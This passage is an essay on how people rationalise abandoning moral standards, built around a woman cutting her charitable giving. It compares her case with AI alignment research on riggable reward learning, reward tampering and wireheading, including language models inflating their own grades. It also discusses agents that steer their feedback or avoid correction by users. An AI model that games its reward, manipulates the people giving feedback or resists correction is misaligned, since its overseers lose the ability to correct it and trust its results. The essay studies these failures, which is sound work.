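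These experiments show that a false explanation can become a real opinion. If the woman tells her friends that generosity only requires 2%, and explains why, she may come to believe it even if she first said it only to get through an awkward dinner. But the participants in Sweden had nothing to excuse and no reason to want the reversed answer to be true. Their change of mind is evidence about how arguing for a position affects people, but weak evidence about whether guilt makes them look for one. They also changed their minds about public policy, and people may give up opinions on policy more easily than the standards by which they judge themselves.

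### Keeping the rule and bending its use

Other experiments show people acting in their own interest without changing their principles. *In a Very Different Voice* (Daniel Batson and colleagues, 1997) describes experiments in which participants assigned one task to themselves and another to a stranger, who would think the assignment had been made by chance. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered nothing. The researchers gave participants a coin and told them that most people thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance at the better task, for instance by flipping the coin.

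About half the participants flipped the coin. Around 90% of them gave themselves the better task, when a fair coin should have produced about 50%. Presumably some of them lost and flipped again, or decided only after the flip which side stood for which task. They also rated their decision as more moral than people who took the better task without flipping rated theirs. In a later experiment by Batson and colleagues, people who flipped the coin in front of a mirror gave themselves the better task only half the time.

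The participants seem to have kept fairness as their standard and cheated on it in a way that let them feel they had met it. If they had replaced it with a principle that let them take what they wanted, they would have had no use for the coin, and the mirror shouldn't have made much difference. The woman did something similar in her first December, when she still accepted the 10% rule but claimed an exception because of the boiler.

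Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The Motivated Use of Moral Principles*, found a similar pattern in judgments about other people. They asked whether it was right to sacrifice one man to save a larger group. The man was called Chip Ellsworth III in one version and Tyrone Payton in the other, names that Americans tend to associate with white and black men respectively. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice Chip than Tyrone. In another study, conservatives were more willing to accept the unintended killing of Iraqi civilians than of American ones, while liberals showed no significant difference.

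When the liberals saw both versions in turn, they answered the second to match the first, which suggests that they thought the principle should apply to everyone, not that white lives counted for less. Most people accept both that numbers matter and that one shouldn't kill an innocent man, so they can cite whichever principle supports the answer they prefer without giving up the other. The participants in Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner's admissions experiment may have been doing the same with board scores and school records.

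### Why conduct alone cannot settle it

Suppose we knew everything the woman does and would do in any other situation, including every answer she would give if we questioned her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that we still couldn't work out her values from this alone. They were writing about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the problem is just as hard for a human judge.

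They divide an agent into a set of values and a planner, which takes the values and produces behaviour. A perfect planner always does what serves the values best, whereas a human planner makes mistakes. We see only the behaviour, and many different pairs can produce it. For instance, all of these pairs lead to a gift of £800:

- She values giving as V0 does, and her planner is weak-willed or good at fooling itself.
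- She accepts V1 and would rather keep any money that V1 doesn't require her to give, and her planner works well.
- She values doing exactly what she does, whatever that is, and her planner is perfect.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and her planner reliably picks the worst option.
- She values nothing at all, and her planner produces the same behaviour anyway.

In fact any values will fit, because one can always combine them with a planner that ignores them and behaves as she does.

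The last three pairs are silly, but preferring the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, doesn't exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Let K be that length for her behaviour. The silly pairs have a length of K plus a small constant, since they only require a description of what she does plus "and that is what she wants", or something equally short. No pair can be much shorter than K, because running the planner on the values reproduces her behaviour. So the silly pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. A description of her actual values and weaknesses will probably be longer, because it also has to separate her values from her mistakes.

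To get any further, a judge has to assume something that the behaviour doesn't show. Most of us assume that people usually try to get what they want, that they judge better when they are calm than when they are defending themselves, and that someone who is embarrassed about breaking a rule probably still accepts it. These assumptions are reasonable, and we could hardly understand each other without them. But interpreting the experiments also depends heavily on them, because a student who rates the pegs +1.35 may really remember enjoying them, or may not want to look like someone who lies for a dollar.

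### What a judge can look for

Under these assumptions, some observations support a changed standard over a convenient explanation. The easiest to check is whether she applies the new standard to other people. Suppose a colleague also earns £40,000 and gives £800. He scores 10 out of 10 under V1 and 2 under V0. If she privately thinks he is stingy, her 2% rule is an excuse she makes only for herself.

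It is best to ask her about the colleague before anyone mentions her own gift. The liberals in Uhlmann and colleagues' study matched their second answer to their first, so if she has just defended her £800, she may approve of his gift to be consistent. Her earlier view of such gifts also matters. Many people hold themselves to 10% without expecting it of anyone else, and if she never minded what her colleagues gave, her not minding now is little evidence either way. If she used to think 2% was stingy in other people and now thinks it is generous, she has probably changed her standard, or at least extended her excuse to everyone.

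Someone judging her revision can also wait until she no longer needs the excuse. Suppose she gets a bonus the following year and gives £4,000. V1 requires only £800, so the other £3,200 doesn't raise her score. If she is relieved to be doing better, she evidently thought she had been falling short. If she regards the extra money as a pleasant but optional gesture, she is still applying V1 after it has stopped being useful to her, which is some evidence that it is a real standard.

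Persistence is weaker evidence when she has repeated her reasons in public, since people remember what they have said and may not want to contradict it. The false answers in Strandberg and colleagues' study lasted a week without being useful to anyone. A real change of values can also be short-lived. Someone may sincerely decide in December that 2% is enough and change their mind in March.

The most informative sign is usually whether she follows the new standard when it requires her to give more. If her salary rises to £50,000, a 2% rule requires £1,000, which is £200 more than she gave before. If she then decides that generosity means giving £800, she has been fitting the rule to the gift. If she has given only £400 by Christmas, V1 scores her at 5, and we can see whether she gives another £400 or lowers the rule to 1%. Asking her to rate the importance of generosity would tell us much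 less, because she can rate it highly without giving any more money.

Failing this test is harder to interpret than passing it. Batson's participants acted unfairly to avoid a dull task, but they seem to have gone on believing in fairness. The woman might likewise believe in giving 2% and fail to do it, or avoid working out what 2% of her new salary is. But if she sends the extra £200 without a reminder, it is hard to argue that she only claims to believe in the 2% rule, though she may still have adopted it because it excused her.

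## Check whether the agent steered what it learned to value

Even if the woman sincerely holds the 2% rule, she may have come by it in a suspicious way. Perhaps she promised 10% before thinking much about what generosity requires, then spent the autumn working it out. She had lunch several times with the colleague who gives 2% and kept putting off a call to a friend who gives 10%, with a good idea of what each would say. In this version she didn't abandon a standard, because she was still forming one.

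Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out mathematically how learning can go wrong when an AI system learns what to value from people while already acting on what it has learned. Developers have a good reason to build such systems, because a reward function, the rule that scores a system's results, is hard to write by hand. If people give feedback as the system runs, they can correct the rule when the system finds a way to score well without doing what anyone intended. But the feedback also affects the system's score, so the system can raise its score by influencing the people who give the feedback. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, had traced the problem to a conflict between learning future values and following current ones.

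### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

In the model, an agent acts and observes for a fixed number of steps. A complete history, h, is the full record of what it did and saw, and a reward function, R, gives each complete history a score. A reward-learning process, ρ, is a rule that takes a complete history and gives the probability that each candidate reward function is the right one:

P(R | h, ρ).

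The agent picks the policy (its plan of action) with the highest expected score, judged by whichever reward function it will have at the end. It can therefore raise its score either by doing better on a given reward function or by acting so that it ends up with one that is easier to satisfy.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine which reward function is right, and the agent can only discover those facts. In symbols, there must be some η that gives the probability of each reward function in each possible world μ, such that

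P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

The sum runs over all the possible worlds, and ξ is the agent's initial belief about them. The agent's actions affect how much it learns about its world, but not which reward function is correct in that world.

A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't shift its result on average. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions after history h, each weighted by its probability. The process is unriggable if, after any partial history h′, the expected value

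E[e(h) | h′, π, ξ]

is the same for every policy π. If two policies give different averages, the process is *riggable*, and the agent can push what it learns in a chosen direction. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because someone who is only discovering facts can't expect in advance to change their mind in a particular direction. The reverse doesn't always hold.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, whose answer settles the matter. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1. The child always does what the parent says, but what kind of learning process this is depends on what the child expects the parent to say.

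| What the child expects | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, whatever the other would say | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

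If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and asking either of them reveals it. If they disagree and the child knows which career each favours, the child can get 10 by asking the mother or 1 by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues say this isn't really learning, since the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. The woman did much the same when she chose her lunches.

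If the parents answer independently, asking either one gives an even chance of each career, so the child can't make one career more likely by choosing whom to ask. But in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice still matters. A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain that banking is right without knowing what the father thinks, so banking must be right even in the world where he disagrees. By the same reasoning, a child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of medicine, so medicine must also be right in that world. No η can make both certain, so the career depends partly on whom the child asks.

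### Paying to learn the convenient thing

Suppose asking the mother subtracts 1 point under either reward function. A child who knows that she will say "banker" and that the father will say "doctor" still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is better than 1. Yet this choice is worse under both of the functions the child was choosing between, because asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 under the banker's function and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's.

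Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent following its best policy under an unriggable process never acts in a way that is certain to do worse than an alternative by every candidate reward function. Roughly, the average reward function is the same whatever the agent does, so such an act would also do worse by the average. A riggable process doesn't always lead to such a sacrifice, but one can always replace the candidates with other reward functions, without changing how the agent chooses between them, so that its best policy is worse than some other policy by every candidate.

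The proof shows how to do this. If a process is riggable, then at some point two acts, a and b, lead to different average reward functions. The proof replaces the function that a leads to with one that scores a at 1 and b at 2, and the function that b leads to with one that scores a at −1 and b at 0. Both new functions rate b one point higher than a. But each act is scored by the function it leads to, so the agent gets 1 for a and 0 for b, and it does a.

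The same problem could arise for the woman. Suppose every £800 she gives or spends costs her a point, and £4,000 is the most she would consider giving. If her friend persuades her of the 10% rule, she gives £4,000 and scores 10 − 5 = 5. If her colleague persuades her of the 2% rule, she gives £800 and scores 10 − 1 = 9. Now suppose she knows that she will end up talking to her friend unless she takes a weekend course on living without guilt, whose teacher would persuade her of the 2% rule. The course costs £1,000 (1.25 points), so taking it would raise her score from 5 to 7.75. Yet by either rule, she would do better to give the £800 and skip the course.

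Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a version of the career example, in a grid four squares wide and three high. From the start, the money is one square north, the stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Reaching the money adds 10 under the banker's reward function, reaching the stethoscope adds 1 under the doctor's, and each move subtracts 0.1 under both. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and gets an answer. If it asks neither, it treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. The researchers compared this ordinary learner with one for which the right career is whatever the mother would say, whether or not it asks her.

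| What the parents will say | What the ordinary learner does | Score by its own reckoning | True score | Comparison agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks neither and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

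When the mother is certain to say "banker", the comparison agent goes straight to the money. The ordinary learner walks to her and back for an answer it can already predict, because banking becomes the right career only once it has received her answer. A manager who has made up her mind might commission a consultant's report for a similar reason. The detour lowers the learner's reward by 0.4 under both reward functions.

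When each parent could give either answer, the ordinary learner asks the father because he is nearer. Half the time the mother would have disagreed, so the learner collects the wrong object and scores −0.3, which brings its true average down to 2.45. But this score is "true" only because the researchers stipulated that the mother is right. If they had chosen the father, asking him would have been the best policy. The pointless question, by contrast, is a waste whichever parent is right.

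### What an unriggable process still allows

A chess example from Armstrong and colleagues shows how much manipulation is possible even when the agent can't rig the process. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent gets 1 point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards without swapping the sides. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that swaps is always rewarded for losing, which is much easier to do on purpose than winning.

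A person could do something similar with two respectable principles. The woman might earn £40,000 in good years and £10,000 in bad ones, with both equally common, and follow the 10% rule half the time and the 2% rule the other half. If she follows the 10% rule in good years and the 2% rule in bad ones, she gives £4,000 in a good year and £200 in a bad one, a total of £4,200. If she swaps the rules, she gives £800 in a good year and £1,000 in a bad one, a total of £1,800. Someone who only counted how often she held each principle would see no difference.

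Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same average results as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. But the equivalent process can yield peculiar values, so being uninfluenceable doesn't guarantee sensible ones. In one version they give for the child whose parents answer independently, if both parents say "banker", the right reward function is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's.

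### Not asking

The ordinary learner does worst when both parents are certain to say "doctor". If it asks the father, the best it can score is 0.7. If it asks neither parent, it can still count banking as half right, so it chooses banking and scores ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 by its own estimate. Its true score is −0.1. This time, the true score is the same whichever parent the researchers chose as the authority, because both would have said "doctor".

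People also avoid questions whose answers might oblige them to do something. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked participants to choose between two ways of paying themselves and a stranger. Option A paid the participant $6 and the stranger $1, while option B paid each of them $5. When participants could see all the payments, 74% chose B. Other participants saw only their own payments. They knew there was an even chance that the stranger's payments were swapped, which would make A better for both, and they could find out for free by clicking a button. According to Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, 44% didn't click, and 86% of those chose A.

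Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether participants were merely avoiding an extra click. Students had to open one of two folders, only one of which showed the stranger's payments, so finding out took no extra effort. Still, 53% chose not to know. When the two players' interests conflicted, fair choices fell from 78% with full information to 22% when students could avoid the information, compared with a fall from 74% to 37% in the original. The experiment was small, with only half of its 54 students making the decisions.

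*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a later meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, confirms the basic finding. Across 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, 40% of people avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when the experimenters provided it. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies, and that changing the default option can change that share considerably.

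Some of these people may not have been paying attention. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) gave the same people several decisions. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5% left the charity's payment hidden. When they divided it between two charities and had nothing to gain, 20.4% still left one charity's payment hidden. Of those who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, only 21% behaved as people seeking an excuse would be expected to. These people looked whenever they had nothing to gain, and they chose generously when they could see everything but selfishly when they could avoid looking. Another third didn't look in any setting, even when one option was plainly better.

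These figures come from patterns of choices, so they are only a rough guide to motives. The meta-analysis also found that people who chose to find out were seven points more likely to be altruistic than people who were simply given the information, according to *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, its researchers' article in Scientific American. So people seem to ask partly because they want to do right, and some probably avoid asking partly because they want an excuse.

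The parallel with the agent on the grid is imperfect. Spiekermann distinguishes facts about what an act will do from facts about which norm applies. Dana, Weber and Kuang's participants avoided finding out what option A would do to the stranger, whereas the agent avoids finding out which reward function is right. The agent could also predict the answer, which the participants didn't know. But Spiekermann mentions that some participants may believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. If so, the two cases are closer, because clicking the button changes what the participants' own standard requires of them, just as asking a parent changes the agent's reward function.

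An experiment by the economist James Konow, which Spiekermann also describes, involves the standard more directly. Everyone stuffed ten envelopes, but one person in each pair arbitrarily earned more credit per envelope. That person then divided the pair's joint earnings and kept 59% on average. Next, the same people divided money between two others with the same arbitrary difference in credit, and had nothing at stake themselves. They still gave more on average to the one with the higher rate, while people who hadn't first divided money for themselves split it equally. Some had apparently convinced themselves that the higher rate made a person more deserving. Spiekermann grants that they might instead have identified with the better-paid person.

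### Why this need not be Goodharting

When a child asks the mother and becomes a banker, the fault lies in how the child came to have the banker's reward function. The child hasn't Goodharted that function, because the career it scores at 10 really is what it rewards. The child also hasn't tampered with the learning rule, whereas an agent that rewrote its own utility function would have.

One could still call this Goodharting by treating the right career as the target and the parent's answer as the proxy. That makes sense if there is a right career for the answer to be evidence of, which is what η represents. When the parents are certain to disagree, the process doesn't determine a right career, so someone has to specify one from outside, as the researchers did when they made the mother the authority. Likewise, if there is a truth about what generosity requires and the woman was trying to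 find it, she got a comfortable answer instead of a correct one, which is Goodharting. If she was only deciding what sort of person to be, she steered the decision, but there was no correct answer for her to miss.

A judge can't tell from her behaviour alone which of these happened. Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent with a learning process like this acts exactly as if it had a single fixed reward function, which scores each history by whatever the process would conclude from it. They add that one can't work out from this function whether the process was riggable. The judge therefore has to look at how she learned, including whom she consulted and whether she stopped as soon as she heard something convenient.

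Showing that she could have steered the result isn't enough. Nearly everyone's moral education is riggable in this sense, since people choose their friends and what they read, and they can often guess how these choices will affect their values. The woman may have had lunch with her colleague because they work in the same building. It would be stronger evidence of steering if she had called her friend as soon as she heard that the friend had switched to 2%.

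### Fixing the question in advance

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell an agent to maximize the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can find out what that person wrote but can't change it. If we instead tell it to maximize whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can put in its own. To prevent this, we could tell it to maximize the one the envelope would have contained in an hour if we had never switched the agent on. It could still put in its own reward function, but that would be no evidence of what would otherwise have been there, so it would have nothing to gain.

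More generally, designers choose a default policy. The right reward function in each possible world is the one the process would have taught an agent that followed the default. On the grid, the default was to walk east to the mother, so the comparison agent takes her word as final even when it doesn't visit her.

This has drawbacks. Someone has to choose the default, and if the researchers had chosen to walk west, the father would have been the authority. Designers also have to define in advance what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. Most seriously, Armstrong and colleagues think that a process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". If tomorrow's feedback can change the agent's values, the agent can usually do something today to change that feedback. Developers wanted feedback so they could correct mistakes they hadn't foreseen, but an uninfluenceable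 process requires them to settle much more beforehand.

Armstrong and colleagues hope someone will find processes that are almost unriggable and still easy to modify. Later work suggests this will be difficult. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and finds that each either risks undesirable influence on those people or is too risk-averse.

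The woman could use a version of the same remedy. In June, before she knows how much money she will have left, she could choose three people to consult about giving and commit to hearing all of them. If she forgot, she could ask herself in December what she would have concluded after consulting them. Either approach would protect her from steering her conclusion through her choice of lunches. But if she followed the plan so strictly that nobody else could change her mind, she would have to ignore even a charity worker who showed her in November that she had misunderstood what the money was for.

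## Check whether the agent rewrote its own standard

Suppose the woman kept to her plan, heard all three people out and settled on 10%. In December, having given only £800, she adopts the 2% rule anyway. She can't have steered what she learned this time, because she had finished learning. She replaced a standard she already held with one that her £800 meets.

This looks a lot like wireheading, which means obtaining the signal of success by tampering with its source instead of succeeding. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) traces the word to a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, in which rats could stimulate their own pleasure centres through a wire and neglected their food to do it. A clear conscience is also a signal of success, and the woman got hers without giving any more money. Unlike the rats, who got only pleasure, she also got a new view of how much a generous person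 gives.

### Three ways to judge a change in oneself

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) used mathematics to study when an agent that can rewrite its own goals would want to do so. They started from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that any intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still wants to.

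In their model, the agent makes two choices at each step t. It chooses an ordinary action, and it chooses the utility function uₜ₊₁ that it will have at the next step, which can be the one it has now. A utility function scores each step between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores it expects, multiplying by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each step of delay. The three agents they compare differ in how they calculate the value of an action:

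- The *hedonistic* agent scores the future by the utility functions it will have by then: E[uₜ₊₁ + γF(π)].
- The *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, but overlooks how changing itself will change what it does: E[uₜ + γFₜ(π)].
- The *realistic* agent also scores the future by its present utility function, but foresees that a changed self will act differently: E[uₜ + γFₜ(πₜ₊₁)].

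Here E is an expected value, F is the value of all later steps, π is the agent's current policy, and πₜ₊₁ is the policy it will have after the change. The subscript on Fₜ means the current utility function scores the later steps too.

The woman could reason in any of these ways. Suppose guilt will push her to give £1,600 next year if she keeps the 10% rule, but she will give £800 again if she adopts the 2% rule. As before, she scores one point per £400 under V0 and one point per £80 under V1, up to 10.

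| How she reasons | Next year's score if she keeps 10% | Next year's score if she adopts 2% | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 4 | 10 | Adopts 2% |
| Ignorant | 4 | 4 | Either |
| Realistic | 4 | 2 | Keeps 10% |

In the ignorant row, she expects to give £1,600 whichever rule she has, so the choice of rule seems not to matter. In the realistic row, she sees that the 2% rule will halve her gift, and she still minds the reduction.

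### The chess agent

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves and receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. Its initial utility function, u₁, is that reward. The designer wants it to find good moves, but a bug in the interface lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board.

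Theorem 14 states that for a hedonistic agent, always choosing this modification is an optimal policy. No step can score more than 1, so no plan can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The modification reaches that maximum immediately. If γ is 0.9, the agent gets the full 10 and no longer has a reason to play chess. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its score and would be hard to switch off. It might equally not care whether anyone switches it off.

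According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent gets the same value from two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent at some step. The agent predicts its later actions from its present policy and scores them by its present utility function, so the modification doesn't affect the calculation. The agent therefore has no reason to seek or avoid modifying itself, and could damage itself by accident.

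Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent's first policy is the best one by u₁, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by u₁. Suppose the agent considers a new policy that would act worse by u₁ after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability, so the worse action lowers the expected value of switching, and keeping the old policy is strictly better. The same argument applies at every later step. The chess agent would not use the command, because if it did, its later self would stop trying to win.

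The theorem allows harmless changes, such as faster code. It covers only the situations the agent reaches, and it assumes the agent knows which of its actions will modify it. Hibbard had already proved that at least one of the best policies leaves the utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues showed that all of a realistic agent's best policies essentially do this.

However, Everitt and colleagues point out that their result doesn't stop a realistic agent from tampering with the chessboard program so that it gives full reward for lost games. Such an agent would still have u₁, which depends only on reward. Its designer wanted good chess and would rightly call this Goodharting. An agent can therefore Goodhart its designer's target without changing its own standard.

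### What people mean by wireheading

Everitt and colleagues reserve "wireheading" for subverting the evidence or reward that comes from the environment, such as by tampering with the chessboard program. They call setting one's own utility to 1 "hedonistic self-modification." By these definitions, the woman would be wireheading if she doctored her bank statements to show a gift of £4,000, but not if she adopted the 2% rule.

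Other researchers use "wireheading" differently. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) applies it to cases where an agent's actions physically replace its objective function, which is closer to what Everitt and colleagues wanted to exclude. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) mostly uses "reward tampering" instead, and divides it into tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs. It notes that people sometimes call tampering with the function's code or output wireheading. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, keeps the word for rewriting the reward function's source code. It calls faking the function's inputs "input tampering" and influencing the people who train it "feedback tampering".

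Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, define wireheading as manipulating the process that measures reward. They trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own work. When the grade was the reward, the Llama model's reward for one-sentence summaries rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy, measured separately, was about 0.05. When the reward was the separately measured accuracy, both were about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since models whose self-grades earned no reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Models rewarded by their own grades overrated themselves much less, by about 0.20, when they classified film reviews as positive or negative, a task with clearer right answers.

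The woman also grades herself on a question without a clear right answer. But we can't tell from the experiment whether a model's standard for summaries changed or it just learned to write down high grades.

Whether the woman's revision counts as wireheading therefore depends partly on whose definition one uses, and partly on what she now wants and why. If she still wants to be generous in the old sense and has only suppressed her guilt about falling short, both "wireheading" in the broad sense and "Goodharting" fit. If she now sincerely wants something else because it gives her a better score, "hedonistic self-modification" is more accurate. If she changed her mind because someone showed her that her old rule rested on a mistake, none of these terms fits.

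### The price of never revising

The realistic agent isn't always a good model for how to reason, because it protects whatever utility function it has, including a wrong one. If designers discover that they specified u₁ badly and try to correct it, the agent will resist, because by u₁ the correction makes things worse. Everitt and colleagues add that if designers build an agent whose utility function changes as it learns, a realistic version will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn.

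In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent on a small grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking over the user's square corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent itself change the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

An ordinary agent, which maximizes whatever reward it will receive, sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. The realistic agent touches neither square, but it also avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Much like the ignorant agent, the third agent plans as though its current reward function will govern everything it does later. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds as intended. This short-sightedness lets people correct the agent, but it could also let an agent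 damage itself. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between these designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let users change it.

The same applies to people. If the woman had thought at 20 that generosity meant buying rounds in the pub, a realistic agent in her place would have avoided anyone who might change that view.

One way around this is to treat the standard as an estimate. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that tries to maximize the reward function its users intended, and treats what they tell it as evidence about that function. If it knows the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user's square as soon as possible. The woman could likewise hold the 10% rule as her best guess at what generosity requires. Better evidence could then change the rule without changing what she wants, provided she hadn't rigged the evidence.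 A judge can also ask her what the old rule got wrong. Someone correcting an estimate should be able to answer that, and the fact that she gave less than 10% doesn't show that the rule was mistaken.

### Why people revise anyway

The woman can presumably foresee that a 2% rule will lead her to give less. If she judges by her present values, why would she adopt it?

She may want to stop feeling guilty. Theorem 16 assumes the agent's utility doesn't depend on which utility function it has, and guilt breaks this assumption. Suppose she loses half a point for every point by which she falls short of the standard she holds. If she keeps the 10% rule and gives £1,600, she scores 4 by V0 and loses 3 to guilt, leaving 1. If she adopts the 2% rule and gives £800, she scores 2 by V0 and loses nothing to guilt. Adopting the 2% rule is therefore better for her, even when she foresees all the effects and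 judges them by what she cares about now. In that case she isn't a hedonistic agent, and her revision is more like taking a painkiller, except that the charities lose £800 a year.

Or she may simply choose a little badly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined agents that judge by their present utility function but can pick an option worth up to ε less than the best one. In the worst case, after t steps in which such an agent could modify itself, it may have lost about

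min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

of the value it could still have obtained from then on, measured by its original goals. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the loss can grow from 0.01 to about 0.1 by step 23, and it reaches the maximum of 10 by step 67. This happens because the agent discounts the future. A large loss that starts at step 67 looks tiny from step 1, so an agent that tolerates tiny errors will tolerate a modification that causes it.

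By contrast, Tětek and colleagues found that a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs don't cause growing losses if the agent always chooses the best option by its own lights, because it won't change itself in ways it considers harmful. So the risk comes from careless choosing more than from imperfect values. The results are worst cases for an agent that can modify itself in any way and that nobody corrects, so they don't predict that people will abandon their principles in 67 steps. But they do give reason to doubt that an almost rational agent must be almost safe.

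A third possibility is that the woman isn't a single agent with a single utility function, and that some of her values are better served when others change.

### Alice, Rick and the hidden plan

Shard theory, which the AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022, develops this idea by treating people's values as learned influences on their decisions, or *shards*, each active only in some situations. Most of the brain's detailed wiring starts out more or less random, and reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it. A baby who happens to drink apple juice gets a reward from the sugar and becomes more likely to reach for a juice pouch it can see. Later the baby learns to turn around for a pouch that is out of sight, and then to plan ahead for one. Turner and Pope call this collection of influences a juice shard, and they describe shards as "bidding" for plans,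 which means making some plans more likely to be chosen.

A juice shard favours juice, not reward. An adult who likes juice can predict that an electrode in the brain's reward centre would lead them to drink less of it, so the juice shard counts against the electrode. In this way a shard resembles the realistic agent, because it weighs the future by what it favours now. But a person's shards can conflict over which of the others should survive. For example, someone who is afraid of spiders would often be glad to lose the fear.

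LessWrong's reference page *Value Drift* uses the term for changes over time in the values or goals of a person or AI system, often unintended ones. Turner defines it more narrowly, as reward substantially changing the relative influence of the shards active in everyday situations. His main example is Alice, an atheist who is dating Rick, who is religious. Being with Rick has given her shards that favour his happiness and approval. If she thought about it, she could predict that converting would make him happier and make him like her more.

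An open plan to convert just to please Rick would fail because it would conflict with her other values. In Turner's account, the Rick shards favour the same plan with better reasons: going to church is respectful, church is interesting, she will spend more time with Rick, and she can always leave if she starts to be persuaded. She goes and enjoys it, the reward builds a religion shard, and she eventually converts.

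Turner also argues that reward acts on what a person is thinking, not directly on external facts. In his extreme example, a villain ties you to a chair and stimulates your reward circuits to turn you into an addict. If you could imagine saving a puppy vividly enough, the stimulation would make you more altruistic instead. Turner doesn't think real people can do this, but a milder version may matter for Alice. If she sits in church thinking how interesting it is, the reward should strengthen her interest in church. If she had admitted that she was there for Rick, it might have strengthened her attachment to him instead. Her excuse would then help determine which value grows, and this is one way a false explanation could become a real standard.

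### Whether parts of a mind can hide things from each other

One reader objected that all shards use the same model of the world. If that model predicts that going to church out of respect will end in conversion, Alice's atheist values should be informed by that prediction too, and should weigh against the respectful plan as strongly as against the open one.

Turner replied that some planning happens below awareness, so one shard can call up a prediction that never reaches the others. This was his best guess, and he had already said he was confused about how the hiding worked. He thought it was only partial, which would explain why people can learn to rationalize less. Elsewhere he guessed that even advanced shards have no private world models. Both guesses can be true despite the apparent tension, because shards can share a world model without every prediction from it reaching all of them.

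A case in *peligrietzer's shortform*, a collection of brief forum posts, suggests why the plan would have to stay hidden. Someone takes ketamine before studying maths, and the experience directly reinforces doing it again. But they also learn that the habit has consequences that conflict with their strong existing attachment to studying maths, so they end up more firmly against taking ketamine than before. If Alice's atheism was equally strong and she could see what the Sunday services were leading to, a few pleasant ones shouldn't have been enough to convert her.

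Other readers thought Turner credited shards with too much foresight, since in his account the Rick shards, which are learned habits, predict opposition and disguise a plan to get around it. One reader proposed a more passive process. Alice feels longing when Rick seems distant and is drawn to any thought that promises his approval, however irrational, and her general skill at finding reasons then supplies a justification.

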